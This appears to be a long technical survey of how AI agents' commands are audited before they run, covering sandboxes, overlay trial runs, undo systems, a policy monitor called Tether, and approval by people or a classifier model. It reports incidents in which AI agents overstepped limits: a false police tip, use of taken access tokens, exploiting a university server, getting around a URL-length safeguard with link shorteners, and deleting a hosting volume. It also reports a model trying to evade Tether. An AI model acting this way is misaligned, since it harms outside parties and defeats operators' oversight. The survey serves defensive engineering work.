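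Attempting a proof can also help when the specification is incomplete. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes bugs in blockchain software that proof work exposed after models had missed them in code review. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal version of the toolkit for building Claude agents, which led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, accept in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that these bugs are real. They object that such a run doesn't show that the code is correct, because the model also chose what to prove and how to represent the code.

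Models are getting better at inferring the intended rules. When Anthropic's researchers asked models to review the code without telling them the rules, Claude Opus 4.5 found five of the 21 bugs and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of these results may reflect memory, since recent models could recall most of the bugs disclosed before 2025. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. But June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that specifications written by AI can give developers a false sense of security, according to Inc. Russia.

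Instead of writing a specification for every request, an operator could set a standing policy for shell commands, such as "delete nothing outside the directories assigned to this task". This policy would stop many disasters, including the Steam bug, but not the faulty `find` command, because everything that command deletes is inside `/srv/app/logs`.

That would require a specification for the particular request, such as "delete only files whose names end in `.log` and that are more than 30 days old". If the model writes both the specification and the command, the same misunderstanding can affect both, and the proof will still be valid. The user would therefore have to confirm the specification, but a sentence like the one above is much easier to judge than the order of words in a `find` command.

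In the PocketOS case, even a good specification would not have been enough. A rule against deleting volumes that hold live data would have covered the request, but the harness would have had to check with Railway whether the volume held live data before it could accept or reject a proof.

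## Sandboxes that limit what a command can do

A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system or hardware limits what a program can read, change or contact. The limits are the same for every command, so an operator can set them before the model has produced anything, whereas rule checks, analysis and proof all start from the text of a particular command.

A sandbox limits the damage that a command can do. It doesn't change the probability of a harmful command, which BEAVER and sampling tests bound. A model that writes the faulty `find` command in 1% of runs will do so just as often in a sandbox, but the command can delete only the files that the sandbox lets it reach. The same limit applies to a script that nobody has read and to a command that an attacker has tricked the agent into writing. Anthropic explains in its documentation for Claude Code that permission rules check a command's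 text, while the operating system restricts the running process. The restriction therefore holds even if a command does more than its name suggests.

Security engineers choose the limits by the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access that its task requires.

### What each layer blocks

To delete a file, a program such as `find` must send a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks whether the program has permission, then deletes the file or returns an error. Most sandboxing methods add restrictions at this point.

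The oldest restriction is the user account. An agent that someone starts from a terminal normally has all of that person's access, while a separate account for log maintenance could have write access only to `/srv/app/logs`. However, marking `index.db` as read-only would not protect it from the faulty command, because deleting a file on Linux usually requires write permission on the directory that contains it rather than on the file itself.

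Namespaces give a process its own view of the machine. The process can access only the directories in its namespace, and it may have no network connection. Containers combine namespaces with other limits and a packaged set of files. If a container doesn't include `/srv/audit`, a command inside it can't delete that directory, because nothing exists at that path.

Linux also has a filter called seccomp, which blocks system calls by type, such as those that open network connections. But seccomp can't read the file path in a request, so it can't block deletion in one directory without blocking it everywhere. Landlock, another Linux feature, can restrict access by directory. It treats deleting files and removing directories as separate rights, so a policy could let `find` delete files in `/srv/app/logs` but not remove the subdirectories. Under that policy, the faulty command in the earlier example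 would still delete all three files. A process can't lift a Landlock restriction once it is in place, and every program that the process starts inherits it. macOS has a similar framework called Seatbelt.

With all these methods, the sandboxed program shares a kernel with the rest of the machine, and a flaw in that kernel could let the program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes the separation stronger. The security company Pillar Security gives a start-up time of about 90 milliseconds for one container service and about 150 for a service that uses small virtual machines. If an agent ran 200 commands a day, each in a new virtual machine, the delays would total about 30 seconds a day. Pillar Security also describes an intermediate option, gVisor, which intercepts system calls before they reach the machine's own kernel.

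A network allowlist names the hosts that a command may contact. In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, the command runs in a network namespace with no direct outside connection. It can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each requested host name against the list. OpenAI's staff use a similar arrangement for Codex. The company's published example automatically allows OpenAI's domains and a Microsoft login page, blocks a text-sharing site, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

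Operators can combine file sandboxes with containers. Jarkko Sakkinen, a Linux kernel developer, recommends using a detailed file sandbox inside a container to protect the user's home directory, while treating the container's system files as disposable.

### A policy for the log files

OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a format, still in beta, for setting the limits on Codex's commands. A policy for the log-cleaning task could look like this:

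```toml
default_permissions = "log-cleaner"

[permissions.log-cleaner.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"
"/srv/app/logs" = "write"

[permissions.log-cleaner.network]
enabled = false
```

The `:minimal` entry lets commands read the system files that common tools need. Write access to a directory includes permission to delete its contents. Commands cannot access the network or anything else on the machine.

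| Command | Effect under this policy |
|---|---|
| The correct `find` command | Deletes the old logs |
| The faulty variant | Deletes every file and subdirectory in `/srv/app/logs` |
| `find / -name '*' -delete` | Does the same, but can't delete anything elsewhere |
| `rm -r /srv/audit` | Fails |
| A `curl` request to delete a database volume | Fails |

Under this policy, the third command does no more damage than the faulty variant, and a reviewer can see this from the policy even if they never considered that command.

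The faulty variant still destroys the logs because the task requires permission to delete files in that directory. The policy grants access by path, so it protects neither `today.log` nor `old.log`. A command could also overwrite the logs with false entries, which people might take longer to notice than a deletion.

The operator can narrow the policy somewhat. More specific entries override broader ones, so one extra line could make `/srv/app/logs/index.db` read-only. If the application moved finished logs to `/srv/app/logs/old`, the agent would need write access only there. Running the faulty variant on that directory would delete some finished logs too early but leave the live ones alone. This requires changing the application, which is reasonable for a nightly job but too much trouble for a single request.

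### Defaults in Claude Code and Codex

Most users don't write a policy for each task, so the default settings matter a great deal. Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describe these defaults for agents that run on a user's own machine:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| Where commands can write | Working directory and a temporary directory | Workspace, including temporary directories |
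| Network | No hosts allowed at first; the user can approve new ones | Off |
| Project's `.git` directory | Settings and automatic scripts protected | Entirely read-only |
| Enforcement on Linux | Bubblewrap, which uses namespaces; seccomp filter optional | Bubblewrap and seccomp |

A sandboxed command in Codex can delete a project's source files but not the committed versions, which are stored in the `.git` directory. Codex's recommended starting mode for folders without version control is read-only.

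Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages run outside it and follow permission rules instead. To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic advises running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox program.

Commands can also run outside the sandbox without the user intending it. If a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed by default. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may retry it outside. In manual mode, the user normally has to approve the retry unless an existing rule already allows the command. Administrators can turn off these retries and prevent Claude Code from starting when the sandbox is unavailable.

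Strict settings are inconvenient because some ordinary tools don't work in Claude Code's sandbox. Docker is incompatible with it, and most database programs can't connect because they don't use the sandbox's proxy. A user can exempt such a tool from the sandbox, but it then runs with the user's full access.

Anthropic and Cursor introduced sandboxes partly to reduce interruptions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* says that the company chose a sandbox over more detailed allowlists so that commands could run automatically without network access. Cursor reports that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Neither figure shows whether harmful commands became more or less common.

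Fewer prompts can also give the user fewer chances to catch a mistake. In the auto-allow mode of Claude Code's sandbox, commands that stay inside the boundary normally run without a prompt, even if they change files. If `/srv/app/logs` is the working directory, turning on the sandbox protects the rest of the machine but may remove the approval prompt that would have shown the user the faulty command in manual mode. The user can restore the prompt with a rule that requires approval for `find`, because such rules apply even to sandboxed commands.

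### Secrets and permitted connections

A sandbox needs both file limits and network limits. Without network limits, a misled agent could send private files to an attacker. Without file limits, it could alter the programs or settings that enforce the network limits.

Claude Code's sandbox restricts writing much more than reading. By default, commands can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain passwords and access tokens. The sandbox has no built-in list of secrets to hide, so users have to name the files themselves or block reading outside the working directory. Even with the network turned off, a secret can leave the sandbox if a command prints it, because the harness adds the output to the next prompt, which goes to the model's provider. The model could then pass the secret to a tool that runs outside the sandbox.

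Operators can keep secrets away from commands. Codex's cloud version lets the set-up phase use secrets to install software, but removes them before the agent starts. Claude Code can give a command a placeholder instead of a real token. When the command sends a request to an approved host, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the token, so the command can use the token but can't read it.

A placeholder keeps the real token from being stolen, but an agent can still misuse the access it provides. A sandbox with no network access would have stopped the PocketOS agent's deletion request to Railway. But a developer whose agent legitimately works with Railway would probably have put Railway's API on the allowlist. The proxy would then have inserted the real token, and the deletion would have gone ahead. By default, the proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so it can't distinguish a harmless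 request to Railway from a destructive one.

A token that didn't permit deletions would have been safer, because Railway itself would then have refused the request. Another remedy is a proxy designed to check requests to a particular service. The web version of Claude Code uses one for Git. The sandbox contains only a limited credential, and the proxy outside it checks what the agent is trying to do, for example whether it is pushing code to the right branch, before attaching the real token. But developers have to build such checks separately for each service.

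A sandbox is also software, and a fault in it or in the kernel can invalidate its guarantees.

### Claude's unintended actions on live websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on other organisations' websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

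In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model sent it on 18 July while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The model wrote that the sender recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, and the police department called the delay unacceptable.

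Search Engine Journal describes several other cases:

- An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident.
- Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens that a local government's property map sends to visitors' browsers, and used them to get data that the government normally charges for.
- Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, then exploited a flaw in the university's server to run commands there and finish its calculations.
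- Several models used link-shortening services to get around a limit on the length of web addresses, which Anthropic had imposed on some tools as a safeguard.

Anthropic attributes most of this behaviour to persistence, with the model working around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

In these cases the models acted on outside systems through web access they already had. Even perfect file restrictions on Anthropic's own machines would not have prevented the false tip. A host allowlist would have helped little, because the task involved randomly selected webpages, and a list broad enough to allow them would have included the police site.

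An earlier review also found more problems with configuration than with the sandbox itself. In July, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, then ran automated monitors over recent evaluations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the monitors found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources, but they did find configuration mistakes that models had used. Anthropic has since added a classifier that checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access, and blocks the action before it runs.

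Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report, describes similar problems at OpenAI. Agents working together on a spreadsheet couldn't open each other's local files, so they uploaded it to a public service to share it. During training, other models left notes for separate runs in Artifactory, an internal OpenAI system. Blocking the public internet would have prevented the upload but not the notes, so a network policy has to cover internal services too.

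After the October findings, Anthropic extended an existing cut-off of live internet access to all its internal evaluations. OpenAI had already disabled live access during training. In a test, a developer can often replace real websites with copies, but many users want an agent because it can use the real ones. Those users could run the agent behind a proxy that inspects requests and refuses form submissions. Such a proxy would have stopped the police tip, but it might not have stopped Mythos 5 from querying the property map, because a request for data can look like ordinary browsing.

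## Trial runs, inspection and undo

A trial run can protect the logs from the faulty `find` command, which a sandbox can't do. The harness runs the command but keeps its changes apart from the real files until a reviewer has seen them. Because the harness runs the real program, it doesn't need a description of `find`, as program analysis would.

### How an overlay records changes

An overlay filesystem is a layer that records a program's file changes separately, so that someone can inspect, keep or discard them. Linux has one built in, called OverlayFS. Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, present `try`, a program that puts such a layer around any command. A user types `try` in front of the command, and it runs as follows:

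1. `try` creates an empty directory, the upper layer, and gives the command a merged view of the disk. For each path, the command sees the version in the upper layer if there is one, and the real file otherwise.
2. When the command changes a file, OverlayFS stores the new version in the upper layer. When the command deletes a file, OverlayFS stores a marker there, called a whiteout, that hides the real file from the command.
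3. When the command finishes, `try` lists the recorded changes and asks the user whether to apply, inspect or discard them.
4. If the user applies them, `try` moves the new versions into place and deletes whatever the whiteouts mark. Otherwise the real files stay as they were.

With the three example files, the correct `find` command would produce this list:

```
/srv/app/logs/old.log (deleted)
```

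The faulty variant would produce this one:

```
/srv/app/logs (deleted)
```

A single whiteout can hide a whole directory, so both lists are one line long, and a hurried reviewer could approve the wrong one. A harness should expand that entry into the files it covers, which would show that `today.log` and `index.db` would be deleted. The version with `-o` would list only `index.db`, so a reviewer could spot that mistake without knowing how `find` combines its tests.

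The list gives paths but not ages, though a reviewer can check the age of `old.log` because the real file is still there. A trial also shows only what the command does to the files present at the time. The solver in the earlier example found that the correct command could delete an old, empty directory called `backup.log`, but a trial would reveal this only if such a directory existed.

Some commands have their own dry-run mode, which reports what they would do. Lamprou and colleagues compared `try` with the dry-run modes of five commands. The reports agreed except that `try` showed a renamed file as a deletion and a creation, and listed a log file that the copying tool `rsync` omits from its dry run.

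Trial runs are fast enough for most agents. On five scripts written by ChatGPT, commands took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long with `try`. A command that did nothing took about 165 milliseconds, so an agent that runs 200 commands a day would lose about half a minute. Trial runs can also save time. *hS* (Liargkovas, Jin and colleagues, 2026) runs the commands of a script ahead of their turn, blocks unsafe effects such as network access, and commits file changes only if they don't conflict. Some scripts ran up to 9.3 times as fast as in Bash, though the gain would disappear if a person had to approve each step.

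### Between the check and the commit

After a reviewer approves a change list, the harness should not discard the trial and rerun the command on the real files, because the second run may have different effects. Suppose a log file is 30 days and 20 hours old during the trial. `find` drops the fraction and keeps the file. If the reviewer approves the list the next morning, the file is more than 31 days old, and a second run would delete it even though it was not on the list. An installation script downloaded from a website could also change completely between the two runs. Comparing hashes of the command would not detect either change, because the command's text is the same both times.

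Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. `try` narrows it by applying the recorded changes instead of running the command again.

A smaller problem remains because the real files can change during the review. A whiteout marks a path as deleted, regardless of what the file there contains. If the application starts writing to `old.log` again during the review, applying the whiteout deletes the new entries too. A harness can prevent this by recording each file's version at the time of the trial and committing only if the file hasn't changed since.

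*Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) proposes a rule for agents that try several approaches at once. Each attempt gets its own branch of the filesystem, and once the first branch commits, the system invalidates the others. This resolves conflicts between branches, but the harness would still have to check for changes made by applications that write directly to the original files.

Reviewers can also approve only part of a list, which can leave the files inconsistent. For example, if a command creates a directory and puts a file in it, a reviewer could approve the file but not the directory. `try` warns about such cases.

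### Letting the agent see what it did

The agent can inspect the changes as well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In the reports that showed how the agent reacted, 68% of the agents carried on as if nothing had happened. Of the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss. People are more likely to report disasters than near misses, so these percentages don't describe agents' mistakes in general.

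YoloFS is a filesystem that holds back all of an agent's changes until the user commits them. It takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot, but only the user can commit changes.

The YoloFS experiment used 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as running a code checker, did hidden damage, such as deleting source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks but considered the changes normal in the other three. In one of those three, a deployment script copied the source code elsewhere and deleted the original, and the agent took this to be part of deployment. A user could still have rejected the changes, but no users took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have. The projects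 had at most 41 lines of code, which makes a missing file easy to notice.

Reviewing the effects of commands can interrupt users less often than asking them to approve the commands. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user decisions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. Its success rate was nearly the same either way.

Developers often rely on Git for this kind of recovery, but Zhong and colleagues point out that it doesn't track files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore. An agent can also delete Git's history, which is stored in an ordinary directory. The researchers also found that OverlayFS failed at about 50 layers when they stacked a new one for each snapshot.

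### Acting first and undoing later

Patil and colleagues argue for checking outcomes after the fact, and built the system GoEX to do this. For a database, GoEX can hold a transaction open until the user commits it or rolls it back. This guarantees that the changes can be undone but can make other users wait. Alternatively, a language model writes a reverse operation for each action, and GoEX can test the action and its reverse on a small artificial database.

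For calls to online services, GoEX records which reverse operations worked, so that the model is "wrong at most once" about each. That is acceptable for a chat message but not for a production database, where one failed undo may do serious damage. Developers who need a guarantee can restrict the agent to actions whose reverse they have supplied themselves. To limit damage, GoEX gives the agent only the credentials for services named in the user's request, so an agent asked to send a Slack message gets no access to the user's bank.

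Gyawali and colleagues object that an ordinary overlay makes users decide too early. Other programs can't see the changes until the user commits them, and after that the user can't undo them. Their proposed shell, NaSh, would instead use an inverse overlay, which applies each change to the real files immediately and stores the old versions in a separate layer. The user can then undo a command by restoring the old versions or commit it by deleting them. A long history takes up disk space but doesn't slow down access to files, whereas with ordinary overlays the system has to search through a growing stack of layers.

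A user who finds a mistake can undo the run, correct the script that the model wrote and use it again the next night. With the faulty `find` command, the inverse overlay would store all three files, and the user could restore them a week later. But the application would have been without `index.db` for that week. An inverse overlay therefore helps with recovery but can't serve as a pre-execution audit. Gyawali and colleagues report no measurements of NaSh.

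Undoing an agent's action can destroy work that someone did after it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested files that an agent had edited and another person had then changed. Restoring a snapshot taken before both edits erased the person's edit in all eight cases. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row added later, and the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. The tests made one change at a time, so they don't cover a program that writes during the undo.

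NaSh would detect some of these conflicts by giving each file a version number and consulting the user if the file has changed since the command ran. Version numbers can't catch every dependency between commands. If one command installs a package and a later one installs another that depends on it, undoing only the earlier command breaks the later package without any file conflict.

### Tether: a program that reads the changes

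An agent can produce hundreds of change lists a day. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, have a program review the effects instead of a person. Tether, developed largely at Google DeepMind, builds on `try` and works like this:

1. It runs the command in a disposable overlay and records the system calls that the command makes.
2. A proxy holds each outgoing network request.
3. Tether translates the recorded events into abstract actions. There are 11 kinds, including reading, copying, deleting and uploading.
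4. A monitor written in the proof language Lean 4 compares each action with a policy. The proxy then forwards or drops the request.
5. If the policy allows every action, Tether commits the file changes. If it forbids any of them, Tether discards them all.

The monitor also keeps a sensitivity label for each file. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because copying passed the inventory's label to the report. A checker that reads only the command's text would have to treat both uploads the same way.

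For the log files, an operator could write a policy that allows deleting only paths that match `/srv/app/logs/*.log`. The faulty variant also deletes `index.db` and the directory itself, so Tether would discard the whole run and `today.log` would survive. But a command whose only error was leaving out `-mtime +30` would satisfy this policy and still delete every log, because the policy language has no rule for a file's age.

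#### What the evaluation covered

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions from two collections of system administration and software tasks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless sessions, or 4.7%. In 50 of the 74, the agent had edited a protected file, such as the list of user accounts, without being asked to. In 17, it had read secret files, often because a broad text search opened every file on the disk. Auto Mode, Claude Code's language-model reviewer, caught 91.6% of the attacks with its default rules and stopped 9.7% of the harmless sessions.

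The researchers refined the policy by running it on benchmark sessions, so it may fall short of its perfect score on unfamiliar tasks. The score also excludes sessions that Tether can't follow, including those with database queries or processes that keep running in the background. A stricter policy can block such activity altogether, but many tasks need it. Tether also can't judge an agent's behaviour when that requires understanding the content, for example whether a change to a permitted source file was malicious. This was the case in a further 28.2% of sessions in one collection and 22.1% in the other.

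#### What the proof assumes

The Lean proofs show that the benchmark policy has seven properties, whatever sequence of abstract actions the agent performs. One is that data labelled secret never reaches the agent's prompt, provided the agent hasn't seen any at the start. The proofs assume that the abstract actions accurately describe what the command did. Their accuracy depends on the operating system's kernel, the overlay, the tracer, the proxy and the translation, none of which the proofs cover.

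The translation is the most likely weak point. When a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data passed between them, even if it didn't. This causes false alarms but avoids missing a leak. Early versions still had gaps. For example, they didn't follow hard links, which give one file several names. The researchers had a model try to evade Tether on ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as they fixed the gaps, but ten tasks are too few to show that none remain.

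### What nobody can rehearse or take back

An overlay captures changes to files, but `try` lets commands use the network unless the user turns network access off. If the PocketOS agent had run its `curl` request through `try` with the network on, Railway would have deleted the volume during the trial, and the change list would have been empty. With the network off, the request would have failed, and the list would still have been empty.

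Waghmare and Sufi name three requirements for restoring something exactly. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, whoever undoes the change must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. The PocketOS deletion failed the second requirement because PocketOS needed Railway to restore its data.

| Action | Trial over an overlay | Reversal |
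|---|---|---|
| Deleting a local file | Yes | Yes, if someone kept the old version |
| Deleting data held by an online service | No | Only if the service offers it |
| Making a payment | No | A refund, which may not cover every consequence |
| Sending an email | No | No, once someone has read it |
| Reading a secret into the prompt | No, the trial itself discloses it | No, though the owner can replace a password |

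When an action can't be exactly reversed, a further action may make up for some of the harm. *POLAR* (2026) traces this idea to the saga pattern, which database researchers introduced in 1987. The pattern divides a long task into steps and pairs each with a compensating step, such as a refund for a payment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying actions in advance as fully, partly or not compensable, and requiring explicit authorisation for those that can't be compensated.

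Restoring the agent's own files can make matters worse. If a harness restores a snapshot taken before a payment, the agent may have no record of the payment and make it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, lists such duplicated actions among the known failures after a restart. Only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any form of rollback.

The most direct protection is to hold an outside call until someone approves it. NaSh would block network access by default and ask the user before each call. To ask fewer questions, it would postpone each call, continue with any code that doesn't depend on the answer, and then ask about all the waiting calls together. In one data analysis script, this would replace four questions with one.

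When the rest of a command depends on the reply to a held call, the harness has to release the request before it can see what the command does next. Tether can discard the files afterwards, but it can't recall a request that the proxy has already forwarded. Tether's proxy, like the one in Claude Code's sandbox, can't read most encrypted requests, because the current version of Tether decrypts them only for simulated services. Gyawali and colleagues suggest allowing outside calls only through a few approved tools, where the harness can read a request before it is encrypted.

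Secrets need protection before a trial run starts. YoloFS pauses a command that tries to open a file in a protected location and asks the user about that file. In the researchers' example, a malicious package tries to read the user's login key during an ordinary build. The user sees the request for the key, whereas a prompt to approve the build command would have looked harmless.

Service providers could do more than any harness to let users preview and undo calls. Patil and colleagues suggest that services offer dry runs, as Amazon's cloud platform and the server management system Kubernetes already do for some calls, so that users can preview the result. Gyawali and colleagues propose that developers supply an undo routine with each call, and that the service report in its reply how long the undo remains available. If one service calls others, it would report the earliest deadline among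 them. Railway offers similar protection for a single action by waiting 48 hours before making a deletion final.

Until such features are common, someone has to decide which calls need approval. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools and labelled 115 irreversible. Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with help from an AI system, leaving only 75 unchanged and raising most of the others. Applied to 1,209 recorded harmless sessions, the researchers' approval rules would have required approval 1,904 times, slightly more than the 1,895 times under a rule requiring approval before every change.

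## Approval by a person or a second model

Most users encounter pre-execution auditing as a request to approve or reject a command. The harness shows the command and waits for an answer, which increasingly comes from a second language model.

### What the approver has to infer

Most approval prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The approver has to work out from that line what the command will do on the machine and whether the user's request covers it.

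For the log files, the two prompts would differ only in the position of `-delete`, so the approver has to know how `find` evaluates its arguments. The text of other commands doesn't show what they will do. Zhong and colleagues mention `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally removes old build files and recompiles a program. The project's Makefile defines the `clean` step, so an approver who sees only the command can't tell what it will delete. In one of the paper's two example projects, it deletes only the build directory, and in the other it deletes the source code and the Git history.

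Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of file misuse, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

### How often people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they give plans more thought. (They may also reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.)

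Many users turn the prompts off. According to the same article, 62% of users have either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the use of automatic approval rose with experience, from about 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750 or more. The rate of interruptions also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may be watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. That can stop a long series of mistakes, but a single `find` command may finish before anyone can react. Anthropic notes that manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect users changing the settings to suit their preferences.

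In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These answers are self-reported, and people tend to overestimate their diligence.

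### How well people spot a bad command

Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Claude Code's model reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands.

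The drop from 17% to 5% is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue so far. The overall rate is harder to apply to real work because the testers were not working on their own code and so had little to lose. Anthropic also published the result to support making auto mode the default.

People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these.

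Yan's study shows what people can do under favourable conditions. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any data, recipient or amount involved. The session was short, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one bad command in a whole session. Even so, 12 of 34 participants let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete.

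### Three hours of review a day

If an agent runs 500 commands a day and a person needs 20 seconds to judge each one, the review takes 2 hours and 47 minutes a day. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per decision, which would still add up to 66 minutes. Twenty seconds is not enough for a command that starts a script, because the approver would have to read the script too.

The reviewer spends little of this time on harmful commands. If one command in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer sees one every two days. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who gets more tired with each request. In the simulation, sending the reviewer more actions beyond a certain point lets more harm through, because the extra requests make the reviewer worse at judging all of them. Anthropic's testers got worse in the same way.

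### Review by a second model

Auto mode is the best-documented model reviewer. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic describes three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything run without review, as do commands that match the user's narrower allow rules. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as one that permits any Python command.
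2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can inspect them through version control.
3. Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to a classifier model. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons about it before deciding.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might sway the verdict, or the output of tools. Anthropic found that adding both made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions. But leaving them out means the classifier can lack relevant facts. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up.

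A reviewer who knows what the user requested can judge some commands even when other facts are missing. In the PocketOS case, nobody had asked for a deletion, so a reviewer who had the user's messages could have refused the command for that reason alone.

The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. At that rate, an agent that runs 500 commands a day would get about two false alarms daily. The classifier also missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 8% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it might read "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's history.

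*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a stress test of auto mode using deliberately ambiguous requests. The system as a whole had a miss rate of 81% on 253 actions that changed something, largely because agents made changes by editing files, and auto mode didn't send file edits to the classifier. A classifier's miss rate can therefore be far lower than that of the product that uses it.

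#### Giving the reviewer evidence

A model that reads only text faces the same problem with `make clean` as a person does. Wu and colleagues built Caper, which runs each command in a container without network access, records the command's effects, and gives a model a short report of them along with the user's request. If the model refuses, Caper restores the container to its earlier state.

They tested it on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

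| Reviewer | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | none |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's model, text only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper's model, with effects it predicted | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Caper's model, with effects it observed | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without evidence, the model could reduce harm only by also refusing most of the safe commands. Observing the commands' effects solved this problem, but predicting them didn't because the model remained unsure. The benchmark suits Caper because its harms can't be detected from text, and the researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier. On SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks, replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code reduced harmful outcomes from 14.8% to 10.0%.

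Caper's model took a median of 3.2 seconds per verdict and cost about two cents per task. At that speed, an agent would wait about 27 minutes for verdicts on 500 commands, with no work for a person. CARE reduces the cost by referring only unclear commands to a model.

### Verdicts that change between runs

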